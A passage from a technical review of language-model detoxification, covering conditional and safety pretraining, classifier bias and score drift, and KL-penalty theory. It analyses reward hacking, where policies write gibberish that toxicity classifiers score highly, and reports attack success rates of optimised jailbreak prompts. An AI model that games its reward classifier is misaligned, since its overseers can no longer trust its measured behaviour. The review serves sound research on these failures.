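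Google used the approach in PaLM 2, a large language model released in 2023. Korbak and colleagues cite it as follow-up work that got good results on toxicity by adding control tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining data. According to *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024), which compares what developers disclose about their training data, Google identified the toxic text with Perspective but did not report the threshold or the length of the passages it scored. The paper adds that Google described the control tokens too briefly for others to reproduce them. PaLM 2 is evidence that a major developer adopted the method, but provides little evidence of how well it works at that scale.

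### Adding toxic text on purpose

Conditional training assumes that a model benefits from reading some abuse. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) provides some support for this. Models trained on heavily filtered text generated the least toxicity but were also the worst at recognising it.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further than Korbak and colleagues by adding toxic text, and they did not label any of the data. They trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on about 20 billion tokens of filtered web text plus posts from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse, in proportions from 0% to 25%. They expected the extra examples to give the model a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which later training or steering could then suppress.

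The reasoning is that a network represents many more concepts than it has dimensions, so concepts have to share directions in its activations. A rare concept is likely to overlap heavily with others, and suppressing it will damage those others too. More toxic examples in the training data should give toxicity a direction of its own. In a toy network, the overlap for a rare kind of sequence fell sharply as that kind became more common in the data. In OLMo, linear classifiers applied to the activations were better at detecting toxic text after training with 4chan posts, by about one percentage point on average.

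Li and colleagues then steered the models by shifting the activations of 30 attention heads away from the toxic direction during generation. They also tried DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The table gives Perspective scores from 0 to 100 on prompts from two test sets, including ToxiGen, whose prompts concern minority groups. The last column gives the average cross-entropy loss per token on ordinary web text, in nats (lower is better).

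| 4chan data | Treatment after pretraining | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| 10% | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 0% | Weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| 10% | Weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 0% | Strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% | Medium steering | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% | Strong steering | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |
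| 0% | DPO | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 |
| 10% | DPO | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |

Without further treatment, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. After weak steering or DPO, the 4chan model was less toxic than the clean model given the same treatment, with almost the same loss. The DPO result is particularly useful because it doesn't depend on steering and preference training of this kind is common. The benefit was much smaller with supervised fine-tuning, where scores fell by only about two points on each test.

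The advantage is less clear with stronger steering. The best figures, 2.63 and 7.11, come with a loss of 3.23, or a perplexity of 25 instead of 14. It is fairer to compare medium steering of the 4chan model with strong steering of the clean model, since their losses are similar. The 4chan model then does much better on ToxiGen and slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts. Li and colleagues had used ToxiGen text to study the models' activations, which may help explain why the method did best on that benchmark.

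Li and colleagues' evidence comes from one small model and one extreme source of abuse, although they call their answer to the question of filtering "definitive". Toxicity after steering was lowest when 4chan made up about 10% of the pretraining data and rose beyond that, and they advise developers to find the right proportion by experiment. They also attacked the models with automatically optimised prompts designed to force harmful answers. With strong steering, these attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time against the model trained with 4chan data and 46% against the one trained without it. With only 200 prompts, this difference could be due to chance.

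### Harm labels across 600 billion tokens

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, a far larger scale than Korbak and colleagues used. They replaced the toxicity classifier with one for harm in general, including fraud and dangerous instructions, which scores each text from 0 (safe) to 5. The classifier was trained on 10,000 examples scored by GPT-4, so its training labels were one step further from human judgment than Detoxify's.

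The team tested how often the models complied with harmful requests. After instruction tuning that included examples of refusals, all versions looked about equally safe. Differences appeared when the team fine-tuned them again on harmless school mathematics, which tends to weaken a model's learned refusals.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only texts with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
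| Plus harmful texts rewritten with explanations | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals of harmful requests | 25.1% |
| Plus lessons on why such requests are harmful | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe on this test. Korbak and colleagues found filtering to be one of the better methods, but their experiment measured something different. A model that has never read abuse rarely writes it unprompted, though it may still comply with a harmful request. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model trained without harmful examples never learns how to respond to them.

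The lowest rate, 8.4%, came from a model that had also learned a version of the "bad" token. During pretraining, a program inserted a warning tag at random positions in every harmful text, amounting to 5% of the text's length. The tag is used to reject text during generation, whereas conditional training supplies a token to elicit matching text. A search procedure called SafeBeam writes several candidate continuations at once and checks how likely the model is to produce the tag next. At every step it discards the half with the highest probability, then keeps the most fluent of the rest. The language model serves as its own classifier, much as LaMDA and DIRECTOR did.

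Introducing the tag only in instruction tuning left the rate at about 30%. The model in this comparison had apparently gone through ordinary pretraining, without the rewritten texts, refusals and lessons. Those additions had already lowered the rate to 20.0% without any tag, so the tag's timing can account for only part of the gap, and the result supports Korbak and colleagues' case for early labels less strongly than it seems to. As in 2023, early labelling was compared with supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. The changes had little effect on general ability, with an average over nine benchmarks of 42.8% with unfiltered data and 42.9% with all the added texts.

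Members of the same group later varied when they introduced the rewritten and tagged material. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of model on only safe text for the first 0%, 20% or 60% of the 600 billion tokens before adding this material. They trained a fourth model on only safe text throughout.

The best time to start depended on how the model would generate text. With SafeBeam, which relies on the tag, starting immediately worked best. With ordinary sampling, the safest models straight after pretraining had started at 20% or 60%, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at 20% gave the best results with ordinary sampling. Korbak and colleagues found that labelling from the very beginning worked best, which is compatible with these results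 because their method also depends on a token at generation time.

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may absorb safety data more deeply once it has a basic command of language, though they did not test this explanation. Starting earlier means more safety data, so the amount alone can't explain why starting at 20% sometimes beat starting at 0%. An early start did not reduce general ability. The average over seven benchmarks was 37.2% for the model trained on safety data from the start and 36.1% for the one trained only on safe text. On TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge, the gap was wider, at 12.7% against 6.0%.

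## How trained models exploited the classifiers, and what detoxification cost

A model's toxicity score can improve because the model writes less abuse or because it has learned to write text that the classifier misclassifies. To show that a model exploited its classifier, researchers need samples that score well but that people or a second classifier rate as bad. A loss of fluency or variety is weaker evidence, because almost any further training can cause it.

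The failures fall into four groups. Some models wrote nonsense that scored well, and some settled on a few safe outputs. Others avoided subjects that the classifier wrongly penalised. A model could also express hostility in polite words, though there is less evidence that training caused this.

### Nonsense and repetition

OpenAI's sentiment experiment is still the clearest case of exploitation, because the policy trained without a KL penalty wrote gibberish that its classifier rated as almost certainly positive. Faal and colleagues' policy produced repeated word fragments that look similar, but without scores for those samples, they only suggest that the reward was the cause.

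A classifier's scores are unreliable for text unlike its training data, and can be too high or too low. Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, point out that Jigsaw built Perspective for online comments, not for the output of language models. Perspective gave toxicity scores of 0.90 to their detoxified models' description of a beer with fennel pollen and 0.95 to an advertisement for double bass lessons. Stopping a model after exactly 20 tokens can also cut a harmless word short and leave a rude one.

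Models that settle on a few safe outputs exploit a reward that doesn't measure variety or relevance. The toxicity classifier scores these outputs correctly, because they are harmless. Saleh and colleagues' chatbot, which kept asking the same question, is a definite case, because it was rewarded for any question and people rated it poorly. Quark also lost variety when it trained only on the best group, but this result is harder to interpret because overfitting could also explain it. Training on a random fifth of the pool would have separated the two causes, but Lu and colleagues report no such run.

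### False alarms after strong detoxification

Welbl and colleagues studied a model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on a web corpus called C4. They tried three treatments, separately and together:

- They removed documents with a Perspective score above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 and trained a new model on the rest. The strictest threshold left 22% of the documents.
- They filtered the output with their own BERT classifier. The model wrote up to four continuations, and a program returned the first that scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did.
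- They steered the model with PPLM.

The table gives the toxicity probability over 25 continuations, according to Perspective.

| Treatment | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| PPLM | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Training data filtered at 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Training data filtered at 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Output filter | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Data filtered at 0.05, plus output filter | 0.08 | 0.01 |
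| All three | 0.08 | 0.01 |

At least three people then rated each of 300 continuations per version. High scores are rare in detoxified output, so the team picked extra high-scoring samples and weighted the ratings to correct for the oversampling. On average, people also found the treated models less toxic, and their ratings mostly agreed with Perspective's, so the improvement was real. Grammar, comprehensibility and consistency with the prompt hardly changed.

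People considered far fewer of the samples that Perspective scored above 0.75 toxic than the scores implied, and the gap grew as the treatment became stronger. After strong detoxification, most of the samples in this range were false alarms. However, only three samples from the version with all three treatments scored this high, so the size of the gap for that version is very uncertain.

This divergence can arise without exploitation, because a smaller share of a classifier's flags are correct when toxic texts are rarer. Suppose a model writes 500 toxic texts in 10,000, and a classifier flags 80% of the toxic texts and 2% of the harmless ones. It flags 400 toxic texts and 190 harmless ones, so 68% of its flags are correct. If detoxification cuts the toxic texts to 50, the same classifier flags 40 toxic texts and 199 harmless ones, and only 17% of its flags are correct.

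A false alarm is the reverse of reward hacking: harmless text gets a high toxicity score. Once most of the remaining high scores are false alarms, training a model to lower its score further mainly removes harmless text. Welbl and colleagues doubted that further gains on these measures would make people judge models to be any less toxic.

### Text about minorities and in their dialects

False alarms were more common on some subjects than others. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the untreated model's continuations that scored above 0.5, but in 30.2% after training on the most strictly filtered data. For "muslim", the share rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. One of the researchers read 50 continuations to check for false alarms, and judged 32% harmless, 34% toxic and the rest unclear.

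Strict filtering also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Its loss on C4 rose to about that of an unfiltered model a third of its size, and its accuracy on LAMBADA fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. The loss rose by 7% on the least toxic documents and by 34% on the most toxic ones, where some of the increase is an intended effect of detoxification.

Detoxification can also reduce coverage, making the model worse at predicting harmless text about certain people. Welbl and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia sentences from BOLD. The untreated model predicted sentences about actresses and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised the loss more for actresses than for male actors. Among the ethnic groups, the loss rose most for sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the untreated model had predicted best.

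The untreated model's loss was higher on tweets in African-American English (5.53, a perplexity of about 252) than on tweets in White-aligned English (4.77, a perplexity of about 118), and filtering widened this gap. Perspective's own bias probably contributed, since it scored 27.9% of the African-American English tweets above 0.5 but only 15.4% of the White-aligned ones.

When the model continued such tweets, Perspective scores and human ratings showed different effects of dialect. The "Perspective" columns below give toxicity probabilities, while the "People" columns give average ratings from 0 to 1 for 100 samples per cell, so only the comparison between dialects is meaningful.

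| Training data | Perspective, African-American English | Perspective, White-aligned English | People, African-American English | People, White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Filtered at 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

According to Perspective, prompts in African-American English led to more toxicity both before and after filtering. People found no clear difference between the dialects in either case, given standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04.

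Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, compared the dialects more closely. (This is Albert Xu of Berkeley, not the Jing Xu of Facebook's chatbot study.) They used pairs of tweets with the same meaning in African-American and White-aligned English, so a difference in subject cannot explain the results. They also collected 1,000 harmless tweets that mention minorities, using words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

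"Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices" tested four ways to detoxify the medium-sized GPT-2: DAPT, PPLM, GeDi and an output filter that kept the least toxic of ten continuations. The first three raised perplexity on all kinds of harmless tweets, but disproportionately on those written in African-American English or mentioning minorities. With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 for White-aligned English and 4.3 for tweets that mention minorities.

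Stronger detoxification widened the gap between GPT-2's perplexity on African-American English and on White-aligned English. Untreated GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English. When Xu and colleagues increased the strength of GeDi to an extreme setting, the ratio reached almost 400. The gap also grew with the other methods they measured this way. The output filter doesn't appear in this comparison because it leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged.

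Mechanical Turk workers then compared continuations from each detoxified model with GPT-2's, using 50 prompts in each dialect. They rated the detoxified models' text less toxic, but also less fluent for every method except DAPT. Quality fell further for prompts in African-American English, especially in staying on topic. Workers preferred GeDi's continuations on topicality only half as often for these prompts as for White-aligned ones. The exact figures are uncertain with so few prompts, but all the methods showed the same pattern.

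Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the toxicity data. Raters who don't know African-American English may mistake it for abuse, and many abusive comments target minorities, so both the dialect and identity words correlate with toxicity labels. A classifier learns this correlation, and a method that uses the classifier steers the model away from those words as well as from abuse. Part of the loss arose because the researchers trained on comments and tested on tweets. That mismatch could raise perplexity for every group, but it doesn't easily explain why stronger detoxification widened the gap between dialects.

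Avoiding a subject can itself be harmful. Xu and colleagues cite Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam. They also warn that speakers of African-American English might have to switch dialects to get useful answers.

### What this suggests about reinforcement learning

Neither study trained a model with reinforcement learning. They mostly tested filters and methods that steer a model as it generates text. The exceptions, filtered pretraining and DAPT, used ordinary next-token prediction. Their results show that a classifier's errors can pass into a language model, but any estimate of how much those errors affect a policy gradient is partly inference.

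The inference is fairly strong, because a policy gradient acts directly on the score. Suppose a policy's texts usually earn a reward of 0.95, and a harmless sentence about a gay couple earns 0.70 because the classifier gives too much weight to one word. The sentence's advantage is −0.25, so training makes it less likely. If the error recurs whenever the subject comes up, the policy learns to avoid the subject.

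Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their Quark models inherit Perspective's biases, but they did not measure the effect on text about minorities. Faal and colleagues designed their reward model to avoid this problem, but they did not check whether the policy stayed on topic when a prompt named a minority.

A small change in perplexity wouldn't settle that question, as Welbl and colleagues prove for output filters. Suppose a filter accepts every text it approves of, and accepts any other text with a small probability $\epsilon$. If the original model gives a text of $n$ tokens the probability $p(x)$, the filtered system gives it

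$$p'(x) = \frac{p(x)\,c(x)}{Z} \ge \epsilon\,p(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is the chance of acceptance, which is never below $\epsilon$, and $Z$ is the average chance of acceptance, which is never above 1. Taking logarithms and dividing by $n$ shows that the loss per token can rise by at most $-\frac{1}{n}\ln\epsilon$.

With an $\epsilon$ of one in 100 million, a biased filter that rejected every text about actresses would almost entirely stop the system from writing about them. Yet the loss on a 100-token text could rise by at most 18.4/100, or 0.18 nats per token, because the filter's penalty applies once per text and is averaged over all the tokens. A rise of that size would increase perplexity by about 20%.

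A large rise in loss on text about one group is therefore evidence of bias, but a small rise doesn't rule bias out. The bound applies only to output filters, though Welbl and colleagues advise the same caution with other methods.

### Hostility in polite words

Language models can also write toxic text that current classifiers fail to detect, as *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2023) reports.

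The standard test adds to the problem because Perspective scores the continuation without its prompt. Welbl and colleagues' instructions to raters include the sentence "Poor people don't deserve to live in nice houses." If the prompt ends at "live", the model contributes only "in nice houses", which completes an insult but is harmless when scored alone. Raters, who saw the prompt, were instructed to count this as toxic.

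It is less clear that detoxification pushed models toward this kind of text. The best hint is the gap between Peng and colleagues' classifier and their human judges, which could be due to chance. Facebook's "calm" chatbot did well only on the automatic test, but its developers had asked for a calm style directly, so the style didn't come from optimizing a toxicity score.

DeepMind's ratings do not settle the question either, because only 35% of the rated samples, about 105 per model, came from the band that Perspective scored as least toxic. If one text in a thousand in that band were abusive, the raters would probably have seen none. The study was much better suited to finding false alarms than missed abuse. People would have to read many low-scoring continuations, with their prompts, from before and after training to find missed abuse.

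### Testing a model with the classifier that trained it

Many of these experiments used the same classifier for training and testing, so any abuse that the classifier missed was not penalized in training or counted in the test.

Suppose that before training, a model writes 100 abusive texts in every 10,000, and its classifier flags 90 of them. After training, the model writes 20, and the classifier flags only 2 because most of the remaining texts are of a kind it misses. By the classifier's count, abuse fell by 98%, but the true reduction is 80%. A second classifier that misses a random tenth of all abuse would flag 90 texts before training and 18 after, which gives the correct 80% reduction. A second classifier with the same blind spots as the first would also overstate the reduction.

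| Experiment | Classifier in training or filtering | Classifier in the test | Did people rate toxicity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, toxic comments | Trained on Jigsaw data | The same | Yes |
| Lu and colleagues | Perspective | Perspective | Yes |
| Wu and colleagues | Perspective | Perspective | No |
| Korbak and colleagues | Detoxify | Detoxify | No |
| Faal and colleagues | Their own BERT network | Perspective | No |
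| Welbl and colleagues, output filter | Their own BERT network | Perspective | Yes |

A separate classifier helps most when it was trained on different data. All the classifiers in the table were trained on ratings of online comments, mostly under Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, so they probably share some errors. They can detect when a policy exploits a quirk of one network, but not when it exploits a gap in the definition.

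Welbl and colleagues also compared both of their classifiers with human ratings. The BERT network's rank correlation with the ratings stayed about the same, at 0.59 without the output filter and 0.62 with it. It should have dropped if the filter had selected text that exploited the network. Perspective's correlation fell from 0.49 to 0.35, even though Perspective played no part in the filtering. A likely reason is that the team used Perspective to pick high-scoring samples for rating, and in detoxified text many of those are Perspective's mistakes. Choosing among four continuations gives a system little opportunity to exploit a classifier, so this result is weak evidence about a policy trained on millions of samples.

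Human ratings avoid the errors that classifiers share, but they are expensive and inconsistent. DeepMind's raters had an agreement score of 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The instructions didn't make clear how to rate sarcasm, quoted abuse, or rudeness about Nazis. The work was also unpleasant, and 62% of the raters reported at least once during the task that it affected their well-being more than similar work without toxic text.

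### Scores from different dates

Even an independent classifier gives unreliable comparisons if it changes between measurements. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023 and reported 49% fewer toxic prompts, though the counts in their table (21,744 before and 11,676 after) give 46%. Gehman and colleagues had chosen 25,000 full sentences that scored at least 0.75, but only 5,228 still scored that high.

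Many of the changes corrected obvious errors. The older version of Perspective gave 0.87 to a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, and the newer one gave it 0.01. The score for a question about developing an "IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02, while the score for a sentence that called its own authors "consummate bullshitters" rose from 0.10 to 0.78. A policy trained on the older version could have learned to avoid mentioning the football club while continuing to swear.

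Researchers often rescored the continuations but kept the old labels for the prompts. Pozzobon and colleagues found that this made models look less toxic than rescoring both did, especially on toxic prompts. This is probably because about half of the prompts with the old "toxic" label are mild by the newer standard and lower the group's average.

The changes also affected HELM, a public benchmark that compared 37 language models. Its maintainers scored each model when they added it and did not update the score afterward. In April 2023, when the benchmark was only about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same texts. The share of toxic continuations changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd.

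Changes in Perspective's scores also affected comparisons between detoxification methods. UDDIA, a steering method from late 2022, had a published expected maximum toxicity of 0.332. A few months later, rescoring the same text with Perspective gave 0.236. The UDDIA paper had compared the method's new scores with older scores for other methods, taken from the *DExperts* paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the methods together, UDDIA did worse relative to the others than in the original comparison, and DAPT did better.

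They could correct this comparison because the researchers had released or shared the text their models generated. They advise publishing model outputs with the date of scoring, and rescoring old outputs whenever methods are compared. For living benchmarks such as HELM, they suggest rescoring a fixed set of texts whenever a new model is added, and rescoring every earlier model if those scores have changed.

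## What the KL penalty does and where it fails

Many of the policy-gradient experiments relied on a KL penalty to stop the policy from exploiting its reward. The penalised objective has an exact optimal solution, and the formula for that solution shows which kinds of exploitation the penalty can prevent.

### The best policy under a penalty

For a given prompt, let $\pi_0(y)$ be the reference model's probability of writing the text $y$, and $r(y)$ the reward for it. Training tries to maximise

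$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

Now define a new distribution that multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by an exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this for the reward in $J$ cancels $\pi_0$ and leaves

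$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence in the second is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, and maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the divergence from $\pi^*$. Ziegler and colleagues mentioned this optimum in 2019 without deriving it. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) gave a proof along these lines in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*.

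Only differences in reward affect the best policy, which multiplies the odds of text $a$ against text $b$ by $e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$. The effect of a given $\beta$ therefore depends on the scale of the reward. Suppose a classifier rates two texts 90% and 99.97% likely to be positive, and $\beta$ is 0.15. If the reward is the probability, the second text's odds against the first roughly double. If the reward is the log odds, as in OpenAI's sentiment experiment, they grow by a factor of more than $10^{16}$.

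### A worked example with three replies

Suppose a model can give only three replies to a prompt. The reference model writes a civil reply with probability 0.60, a toxic one with probability 0.3999 and gibberish with probability 0.0001. The classifier gives them rewards of 0.90, 0.10 and 1.00, so the gibberish wrongly gets the highest reward. The table shows the best policy for several values of $\beta$.

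| $\beta$ | Civil | Toxic | Gibberish | Average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60.0% | 39.99% | 0.01% | 0.58 | 0 |
| 1 | 76.9% | 23.0% | 0.01% | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| 0.01 | 21.4% | 0% | 78.6% | 0.98 | 6.83 |

At a $\beta$ of 1, almost a quarter of the replies are still toxic because the penalty is too strong. At 0.1, the policy is nearly perfect. At 0.01, it mostly writes gibberish. The gibberish becomes more likely than the civil reply when $\beta$ falls below about 0.0115. At that point, its 0.1 advantage in reward offsets its being 6,000 times less likely under the reference model.

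The average reward rises with each row of the table, so it gives no warning. The divergence might not look alarming either, since 6.83 nats is below OpenAI's target of 8 nats for its sentiment policies.

The penalty delays exploitation, but it doesn't repair the reward. The classifier ranks gibberish first at every $\beta$, and the penalty only determines how large the gibberish's reward advantage must be before the policy exploits it. If a corrected classifier scored the gibberish 0.50, no value of $\beta$ would make it common, because lowering $\beta$ would make it even rarer relative to the civil reply.

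### The reward as evidence

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula for $\pi^*$ as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, which describes what text is likely before anyone considers the reward. The factor $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior.

The reading is most literal when the reward is the logarithm of a classifier's probability $c(y)$ that a text is harmless. With $\beta$ at 1, the evidence factor is then $c(y)$ itself, and the best policy is

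$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,c(y)}{Z}.$$

If the classifier's probabilities are right, this is the distribution of the reference model's text given that the text is harmless. An output filter that accepts each of the reference model's drafts with probability $c(y)$ produces the same distribution.

With a smaller $\beta$, the factor becomes $c(y)^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a text that the classifier scores as 90% likely to be harmless gets a factor of $0.9^{10}$, or 0.35, while one scored as certain to be harmless keeps a factor of 1. Bayes' rule would give the same result if ten independent judges had each approved the text with probability 0.9. But training uses only one classifier, so a low $\beta$ counts the same score, which may be wrong, many times.

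The Bayesian view separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. PPO trains a network to approximate the posterior, while filters and steering methods such as PPLM approximate it during generation. In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) use this separation to improve agents built on models whose weights they can't change. Their program runs several attempts at a task in parallel, uses a separate network to predict each one's future reward, and repeatedly copies the promising attempts and drops the weak ones. Such a method still targets $\pi^*$, so it inherits any errors in the reward.

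Korbak, Perez and Buckley go further and conclude that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that it fails without a KL penalty, while methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning work well, so the divergence must account for the success. They admit that their view offers little help in choosing settings such as $\beta$. It also doesn't explain why, in an experiment by Bai and colleagues, the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

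### Training without a penalty

When $\beta$ is zero, the reference model drops out of the objective. The best policy then writes the text with the highest reward every time, or any mixture of the top texts if several tie. Korbak, Perez and Buckley call this distribution collapse and distinguish it from reward hacking. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, nobody would want a model that wrote only the best sentence.

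Ties are especially important when the reward is pass or fail. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, analyses a reward of 1 for accepted texts and 0 for the rest. Without a penalty, a policy that repeats one accepted text scores as well as one that writes all of them. Adding the penalty makes the best policy approach the filtered model as $\beta$ shrinks toward zero. The filtered model is the reference model with every rejected text removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up.

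A pass mark also changes the outcome of the three-reply example. If every reply with a score above 0.5 gets a reward of 1, the civil reply and the gibberish are rewarded equally, and the best policy keeps their original ratio of 6,000 to 1 at any $\beta$. The classifier still wrongly scores the gibberish higher, but this no longer affects the policy. The drawback is that the reward also ignores real differences among accepted texts.

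If a filter passes the reference model's texts with probability $A$, the filtered model's KL divergence from the reference is $-\ln A$. For detoxification, this is small. Faal and colleagues found that for 70% of their toxic prompts, at least one of 20 GPT-2 continuations was toxic. If every continuation carried the same risk, about 6% would be toxic, and removing them all would take $-\ln 0.94$, or 0.06 nats. Even a prompt with toxic continuations 99% of the time would require only 4.6 nats. Their KL target was 18 nats, which left a lot of room for changes unrelated to toxicity, such as the upbeat corporate tone of their policy's samples.

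Dymetman suggests choosing the share $\mu$ of texts that should pass and deriving $\beta$ from it:

$$\beta = \frac{1}{\ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} + \ln\frac{1-A}{A}}.$$

A reference model that starts with a pass rate of 10% needs a $\beta$ of 0.23 to reach 90%, and one that starts at 50% needs 0.45. Raising the share of non-toxic text from 94% to 99.9% takes a $\beta$ of about 0.24. The same $\beta$ can therefore set quite different target pass rates for different starting models.

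### Reverse and forward divergence

Researchers call the order in PPO's penalty, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, the reverse KL divergence, and the order in Quark's KL term, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, the forward one.

Reverse KL is large when the policy often writes something that the reference model would almost never write, while forward KL is large when the policy stops writing something that the reference model writes often. Two invented policies for the three-reply prompt show how much the two values can differ.

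| Policy | Civil | Toxic | Gibberish | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops the abuse | 99.98% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.51 | 3.01 |
| Adds gibberish | 54.0% | 36.0% | 10.0% | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Reverse KL penalizes the useful policy slightly less than the harmful one. Forward KL penalizes the useful policy about 30 times as much as the harmful one, because the useful policy has almost eliminated 40% of the reference model's replies. A forward penalty therefore partly works against detoxification, and it offers little protection against occasional nonsense.

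This fits two of Lu and colleagues' results for Quark. Strengthening the KL term raised toxicity slightly, and removing it hardly changed the text. Quark applies the divergence at each token instead of to whole replies, so the figures in the table don't carry over directly. Apart from the KL term, Quark's next-token training, like ordinary supervised training, minimises the forward divergence from the training data to the model, and some of that data is text GPT-2 wrote.

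### Distribution matching

*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) first specifies what the finished model's output should look like as a whole. For example, a developer might require every text to be about sport and half of them to mention a woman. Many distributions meet such requirements, and the method chooses the one with the smallest divergence from the original GPT-2.

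When every text must obey a rule, the target distribution is the original model with the texts that break the rule filtered out. When only a certain proportion of texts must have some feature, the target multiplies the probability of each text with that feature by a constant, then rescales all the probabilities so they sum to 1. For example, if 20% of GPT-2's texts mention a woman and the required proportion is 50%, the constant is 4. This raises the total weight of those texts from 0.2 to 0.8, which equals the weight of the other texts, so each group makes up 50% after rescaling.

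The second stage trains a policy to match this target $p$ by lowering the forward divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\pi)$:

1. A proposal model, at first the original GPT-2, writes a batch of texts.
2. A program weights each text by how much more probable the target makes it than the proposal model does.
3. Training raises the policy's probability of each text in proportion to its weight.
4. If the policy is now closer to the target than the proposal model is, the policy becomes the new proposal model.

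Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues added a baseline, borrowed from reinforcement learning, to make the updates less noisy. When the samples come from the policy itself, the signal for a text $y$ is proportional to $p(y)/\pi(y) - 1$. If a text has a probability of 2% under the target $p$ and 1% under the policy $\pi$, the signal is +1. If its probability under the policy is 4%, the signal is −0.5, and training makes the text rarer even though it satisfies every constraint. Policy gradient training without a KL penalty keeps rewarding an approved text however often the policy produces it.

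They compared the methods on six tasks with the smallest GPT-2, such as including the word "amazing" or satisfying a sentiment classifier. REINFORCE, which had no penalty, quickly learned to satisfy the rules, but it moved far from GPT-2 and produced much less varied samples. Ziegler and colleagues' penalised method limited the divergence, but variety still fell and training was unstable. Distribution matching stayed much closer to GPT-2 and kept its variety within and across samples.

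Distribution matching needed many samples, though. GPT-2 uses "amazing" in about one text in 10,000. With batches of 256, the version with a baseline took a million samples to raise that share to half, and the version without one never reached half. None of the tasks involved toxicity, and the comparison relied on automatic measures. One of these was the divergence from the target, which distribution matching minimises directly, so the variety results are fairer evidence.

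An artificial example by Dymetman shows how each direction of KL can fail when a model is too simple to represent its target. The model generates three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence passes if its last token matches its first. The policy conditions only on the previous token, so it can't compare the last token with the first. The reference model passes 35% of the time. With a reverse KL penalty and a $\beta$ of 0.2, the policy put 97% of its probability on three sequences that each repeat a single token. At 0.1, it put 97% on just one of them. The policy that best matched the filtered model in forward KL remained varied but passed only 39% of the time, hardly more than before training.

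A real language model is far more capable, but no network of fixed size can represent every filtered distribution exactly. When it can't, a small $\beta$ pushes the policy toward the easiest text that passes the filter. In Dymetman's example, gradient ascent also led to a collapse when the policy could see both earlier tokens and could in principle have matched the target.

### Rewards with extreme errors

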